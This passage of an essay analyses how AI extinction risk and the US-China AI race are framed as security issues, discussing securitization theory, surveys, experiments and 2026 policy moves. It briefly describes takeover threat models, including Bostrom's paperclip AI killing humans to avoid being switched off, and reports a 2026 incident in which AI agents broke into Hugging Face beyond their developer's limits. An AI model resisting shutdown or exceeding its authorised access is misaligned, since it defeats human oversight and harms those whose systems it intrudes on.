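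The standard examples of decisive risk are thought experiments about an AI with a harmless goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make paperclips and kills humans so that they can't switch it off. In an older example, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The reasoning in both is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference.

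On the accumulative path, smaller problems build up, and no single AI system has to be that powerful. False content makes people distrust the news, automated surveillance makes them distrust their institutions, attackers use AI against important computer systems, and automation puts people out of work. Society can survive each problem, but each one makes the next harder to handle. Eventually a modest shock starts a series of failures that society can't contain.

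This path resembles the environmental warnings that Hansen and Nissenbaum contrasted with cyber ones, because damage builds up slowly before it crosses a threshold. It also has a fuller cascade than the paperclip story, in which a single actor destroys everyone. Hypersecuritization requires both speed and a cascade. Decisive warnings tend to have the speed, while accumulative warnings have the cascade but become fast only at the end. AI 2027 falls between the two, because its takeover is slow but the killing that follows is quick.

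The difference affects policy. People worried about a decisive event will probably want to stop particular systems from being built, while those worried about accumulation have reason to want more resilient institutions and earlier action on ordinary harms, a response that fits the risk logic Corry described. Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement, so we can't infer from a signature which kind of catastrophe the signatory has in mind.

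### Is there a founding incident?

People who warned of cyber disaster could not point to an event like Hiroshima, which had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Those who warn about AI may now have a small example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The Hugging Face break-in is useful evidence about one possible cause of a catastrophe, because AI agents went beyond the limits their developer had set. It provides almost no evidence of how much harm such a catastrophe would do. Human hackers break into companies too, and this intrusion didn't bring down other parts of society or leave people permanently unable to control the agents. Hiroshima helped people imagine a nuclear war, but people can't extrapolate from this break-in to human extinction.

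The phrase "warning shot" is also an interpretation, since it implies that something worse will follow. Journalists and officials similarly treated the Estonian attacks as a preview of a disaster they had already heard about. The AI case is somewhat stronger, because the people who feared a takeover had specifically predicted that agents would evade their developers' controls. But there is still no example of the later steps in that prediction.

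### Experts who build what they fear

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety introduced the signatories by their credentials. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, the two most cited computer scientists and several people who had written standard textbooks. This is a clear example of technification, since readers are asked to accept a danger because of the signatories' expertise. Some signatories were also running companies that were trying to build the technology, whereas the computer scientists who warned about hackers in 1991 were mostly describing what other people might do.

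People who work on an AI system know things about it that outsiders don't, but they also have a reason to make it sound powerful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm are common and often a distraction. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

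The comparison with the *Challenger* engineers is a good reason to listen to experts, but Price admits that it is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that the signatories fear. The engineers also gained nothing by speaking up, because launching was in their employers' interest. An AI executive might gain from giving a warning, and might also be sincere. Academics such as Stuart Russell have less to gain financially but give similar warnings, so commercial motives can't explain all of them.

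Governments quickly accepted this description of the danger. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited the extinction warning in her annual speech to the European Parliament, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). That month, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that he was no expert and called the statement an "expert consensus".

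The measures were much milder than the language. Sunak and the executives discussed voluntary steps by the companies and a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Von der Leyen proposed a panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the one that assesses climate research. These officials accepted extinction as a legitimate subject for policy, but these examples don't show that they accepted emergency powers. A panel of experts may also keep the issue technical and so do little to bring it into public debate.

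There is no consensus about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, criticizes policymakers for acting as though AGI were about to arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, describes AGI in its subtitle as "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement partly because definitions of AGI vary so widely, from human-level ability to a new kind of superintelligent life.

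Other critics study existential warnings as discourse, arguing that the way people talk about a technology influences how others fund, build and regulate it. This is close to Wæver's view of security as a speech act. Borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they ask whether a warning is true, whether the speaker means it and whether it is legitimate by society's standards. They doubt that the AI warning is true because they think intelligence depends on having a body and sharing a world with other people, and that a language model only calculates which words are likely to come next.

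An AI doesn't need consciousness or human understanding to be dangerous, though this argument may be right about both. It needs abilities, and those have become harder to dismiss. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in 2026, mostly on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, which it could do without a body. But hacking is only one of the skills that a takeover would require. Lindsay's complaint about definitions is stronger, because a warning about "AGI" is hard to test until the speaker says which abilities would be dangerous and why.

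### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023) make a different criticism, which would apply even if the danger were real. In *Existential security*, they respond to political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a security goal. They discuss existential risks in general and mention AI only in passing.

Hobson and Corry's first concern is the word "humanity". People have often used it to exclude those they considered uncivilized, even though it sounds as if it includes everyone. It can also hide how unequally groups create and suffer from dangers. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" will decide what protecting humanity involves and present its own interests as everyone's, within the existing hierarchy of states.

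Their second concern is that existential security blurs Corry's line between threats and risks. Emergency measures against a threat have an obvious target and may end, but risks are conditions that could someday lead to harm, and those are almost everywhere. If officials respond to a risk with the urgency of a threat, they may never run out of things to control. Hobson and Corry's example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis. In their reading, it leads to global surveillance and to policing people before they have done anything.

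The argument about inequality is weaker for extinction than for most dangers. In AI 2027, the generals and billionaires die with everyone else, so "humanity" seems a fair word for the victims. The argument applies better to prevention. Sunak discussed existential threats with three chief executives whose companies had a large stake in whatever rules followed. The extinction statement had some broader support, including from professors at Chinese universities, but most of the people it was meant to protect had no part in deciding what to do.

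Officials responded in 2023 with taskforces and proposals for panels, not the limitless measures that had been feared. This doesn't refute Hobson and Corry, who described a danger that could grow as officials became more alarmed. They leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action or erode ordinary politics.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

*Nature*'s editorial said people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price thinks this is a false choice, because good regulation has to deal with both. He also argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. That reasoning could justify stopping almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough outcome, but Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from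 tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. That figure summarizes expert guesses, so his answer depends on how reliable those guesses are.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction from AI distract people from its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers then asked participants what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would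 matter.

The catastrophic headlines made participants rate an AI catastrophe as more likely, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the first and third experiments. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered those harms more likely than existential ones, but thought both would matter about equally.

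One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction: people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, but they didn't test the effect of years of such coverage. They also measured public opinion, while critics often worry about where governments and donors direct their money and attention.

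Extinction warnings may also do little to engage the public. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but people can agree with that without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to them. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This pattern is consistent with Hansen and Nissenbaum's analysis, since people have no everyday experience of extinction.

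## AI as a race between nations

People who warn of extinction present AI as the danger and humanity as what needs protecting. In the United States, many officials and executives instead describe advanced AI as a prize that China might win first. This is national securitization, in which the danger is a rival state that would use AI to prevail.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. By September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

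A new Manhattan Project is the kind of measure securitization theory would predict, because it gives the state extra powers. But people also use the race to argue for fewer rules. The Trump administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and major AI companies made the same argument when the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend.

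Nobody seems to have applied the word "hypersecuritization" to the AI race, and it only partly fits. In the most alarming version of the race, one country's AI begins to improve itself, and that country soon gains an advantage that even nuclear weapons can't offset. This would be sudden and unprecedented, but the harm would be defeat by a rival, without a cascade from one part of society to the next. Speakers can also point to real arms races, so their audience has more precedent to judge by than people had with cyber disasters.

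### Threat and risk in American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined how Americans describe AI as a security issue. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and the media (CNN and the *New York Times*). They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They treated urgent language and calls for action as signs of threat logic, and references to underlying causes and ordinary regulation as signs of risk logic.

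The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference may come from the institutions' mandates, since a security commission is likely to look for adversaries. They also considered politics, because most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But they had too few texts to settle the question, and one of Trump's orders, from 2020, leaned towards risk.

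Twenty-five hand-picked texts can't show how common either logic is in American government. The main comparison also partly reflects what each author had to write about, and counting codes doesn't separate advocacy from description. For example, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 overview of AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes background reports for legislators. That was about four times the commission's share.

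Most scientists and technical organizations in the sample presented humanity as the thing at risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based because the signatories named an existential danger, called for urgent action and compared AI to nuclear war. They classified three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, as risk-based. The scientists there asked for technical research and international governance, but not emergency measures.

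This classification is debatable. The scientists in Beijing also warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and the signatories of the extinction statement didn't ask for emergency measures either. The scientists at the dialogues had room to describe a remedy, but the extinction statement is a single sentence, so its readers have to imagine one.

### Why great powers rarely unite against a shared danger

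In his 2023 dissertation, Nathan Sears examined why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree that a threat is an emergency. Sears thought two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' attention. Leaders who believe that humanity is at stake may accept limits on their own countries, but if they put national survival first, they build weapons and try to stay ahead, and macrosecuritization fails.

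He expected the outcome to depend on how stable the balance of power was, which groups had influence at home and what leaders believed about the threat. His ten cases were the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. Warnings about proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter at least partly succeeded.

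Atomic energy is the closest case to the AI race. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians wanted it under international control, and the United States proposed this in the Baruch Plan. But the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviets wouldn't agree to stop building theirs until the Americans gave up their own.

In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute written after Sears's death, Haydn Belfield questions one of the cases Sears counted as a success. The great powers agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests Sears could have counted the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a success. With only ten cases, reclassifying one or two matters quite a lot. The cases also differ in how much states had to give up, so rivalry may not explain all the failures.

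*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, adds two causes. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most recognized the danger, giving up the bomb had become costly and difficult. Nuclear war is also unlikely in any given year, so each government can leave the problem to its successors.

The author's forum post about the article applies the second point to AI using an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. They earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The companies would be tempted to keep climbing even if they all belonged to the same country, so ending the rivalry between states might not stop them.

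### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published an essay called "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the American government would take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in a secret effort he called "the Project". He wrote that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that "the United States must win".

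Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory to attack the essay a month later in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three were about an "existential race" with China and only one was clearly about the danger of AI to humanity. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of story that had defeated earlier efforts to protect humanity. He also thought the essay, though presented as a forecast, would help bring about the world it described.

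The word counts are good evidence of what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but they leave out part of his reasoning. He wanted a lead over China partly for safety. He argued that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making sure superintelligence didn't go wrong, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow.

Futerman doubted that a government would use its lead this way. The Americans kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and during the Cold War they worried about a "missile gap". Officials who see AI as a matter of national survival may find it hard to slow down, even when no rival country is close behind.

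Futerman's argument from Sears's definition was weaker. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure to include a response too weak to reduce the danger. Futerman argued that since national securitization leads to this failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. One reader objected that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. Futerman agreed that he had put it badly, called the definition "quite slippery" and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while states still acted effectively.

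This concession leaves the historical claim still to be tested. Testing it would mean judging both whether the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger and whether the danger then fell. These are separate questions because the powers did agree about biological weapons, and the Soviet programme grew anyway.

Other readers thought Futerman had no workable alternative. One expected so much political opposition to sensible AI policy that only national security officials might have the influence to overcome it, especially among Republicans. This reader asked what option remained if states were unlikely either to unite against the danger or to pause AI development. Futerman pointed to ordinary politics, such as technical standards, safety tests and legal obligations, and feared that a security project would push these aside. He also thought a pause might be easier than it looked, because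 on Aschenbrenner's account AGI could require enormous government funding, which governments could decline to provide. This argument looks doubtful now that private investors have paid for so much of the progress.

Futerman argues that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a country falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival finished building the system. This argument doesn't depend on Sears. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case and calls the race self-defeating.

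Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. He may be right, but leaders who feared a first strike could still act hastily in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a country that starts a race might lose it, or that no one might be able to control the AI.

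### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national securitization doesn't always work against humanity's interests. For example, the American government might make AI companies guard their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Even if the purpose is to keep the weights from China, the same security makes them harder for terrorists to get. A government that fears a biological attack on its own territory might also require safeguards that make such attacks less likely everywhere.

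They also give a different account of biological weapons, in which states first dismantled their programmes for national security and only later negotiated the convention that banned them. The United States, for example, gave up its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. If this is right, self-interest helped lead to the agreement that Sears counted as a success for humanity.

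But they accept that the race can make everyone less safe. Governments may militarize AI, take less care and find it harder to reach agreements, and might even attack each other's data centres. In their view, the result depends less on whether a government wants to protect itself or humanity than on what it fears and how it responds. A government afraid of losing control of AI has reasons to cooperate that one afraid of coming second lacks.

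This is more convincing than a general rule for or against national security, though it weakens the case for emergency politics. Futerman also supported better protection for model weights, and thought governments could require it through ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar point about Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results. Pharmaceutical and aviation companies already follow similar rules.

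*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more ambitious attempt to turn rivalry into restraint. It proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power deters the others from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks, whose organization released the extinction statement, has thus presented AI first as a threat to humanity and then as a matter of national security. The proposal requires governments to recognize dangerous projects. If Rendall and colleagues are right that AI capabilities are hard to measure, governments could easily sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

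### A self-fulfilling prophecy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025. He objected to an assumption behind the earlier paper, and noticed that many people no longer asked whether security agencies should take over AI, only how. He uses "securitization" to mean the practical transfer of decisions from civilians to these agencies, which differs slightly from the Copenhagen School's use of the term for a speech act.

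Leicht saw little sign of this transfer. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government seemed no more involved in AI than in car manufacturing. In the United States, venture capitalists funded new models because the models made useful products, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

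Leicht thought that people kept predicting securitization partly because they would benefit from it. Large AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out newer competitors, and defence companies could win contracts. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who opposed regulating AI as a commercial product would agree to make it safer as a strategic one. Other people then adapted their proposals to fit the securitization they expected, which made it more likely.

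He feared that secrecy would weaken expert criticism and democratic oversight, and that a military race would encourage developers to cut corners. He also called securitization irreversible, which seems too strong, since Wæver gives détente as an example of its reversal.

Some of Leicht's evidence is out of date. In early 2025 he could say that general AI systems had only marginal military value, but a year later Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. His main point has held up better, because private companies still build the leading models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues also judged that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Americans could help start a race by saying that one is already under way.

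### The same words for different things

Even governments that want to cooperate may mean different things by AI safety. Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, published between 2023 and 2025. It scored pairs of words by how often they appeared within about 15 words of each other, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always).

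In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health", at 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.383, followed by "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.242. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They think this makes cooperation harder than a disagreement about values would, because the three aren't regulating the same thing.

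The high score for Europe is weaker evidence than it seems, because EU lawmakers repeat the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" throughout the AI Act, and a stock phrase can produce a high score by itself. In the Chinese texts, "stability" scored only slightly higher than "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights/interests" (0.225). The American texts included Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. As Guo and Zhang acknowledge, policy texts also don't show how officials enforce them.

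The study goes too far in claiming that differences in how governments define AI invalidate explanations based on power competition. Two governments can define AI differently in their laws and still compete for the same chips and engineers. But the study does give good reason to ask what each government means by a word before assuming that they agree because they both use it.

### Words and measures in 2026

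In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most drastic American AI proposal of the year and one unrelated to beating China. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

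Sanders later called AI a "national emergency", which presents the nation as what needs protection, but the danger he described was the technology. The ban would be an exceptional measure, and Congress has not passed it. Sanders and Casar proposed it through an ordinary bill and did not ask the president to act without Congress.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This promise appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*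 (November 2026).

The two leaders said they wanted to protect human control, a position close to the great-power consensus that Sears thought necessary. But they announced no exceptional measure. The concrete steps had come after an earlier summit in September, when the United States announced two normal diplomatic measures, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke of human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants to protect humanity by having all nations agree that humans must stay in control of AI. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These are mostly the kind of precautions that risk logic recommends,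 and other countries have not yet agreed to them.

China's proposed export controls are closer to national securitization. In October its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but would not restrict foreigners from using them through websites and apps. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would therefore protect China's technological position and perhaps also potential victims of misuse.

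ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that the full controls are still a draft, but exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance. Because it already applies, the registration requirement is more binding than anything Trump and Xi announced in Shenzhen, although it is routine trade administration.
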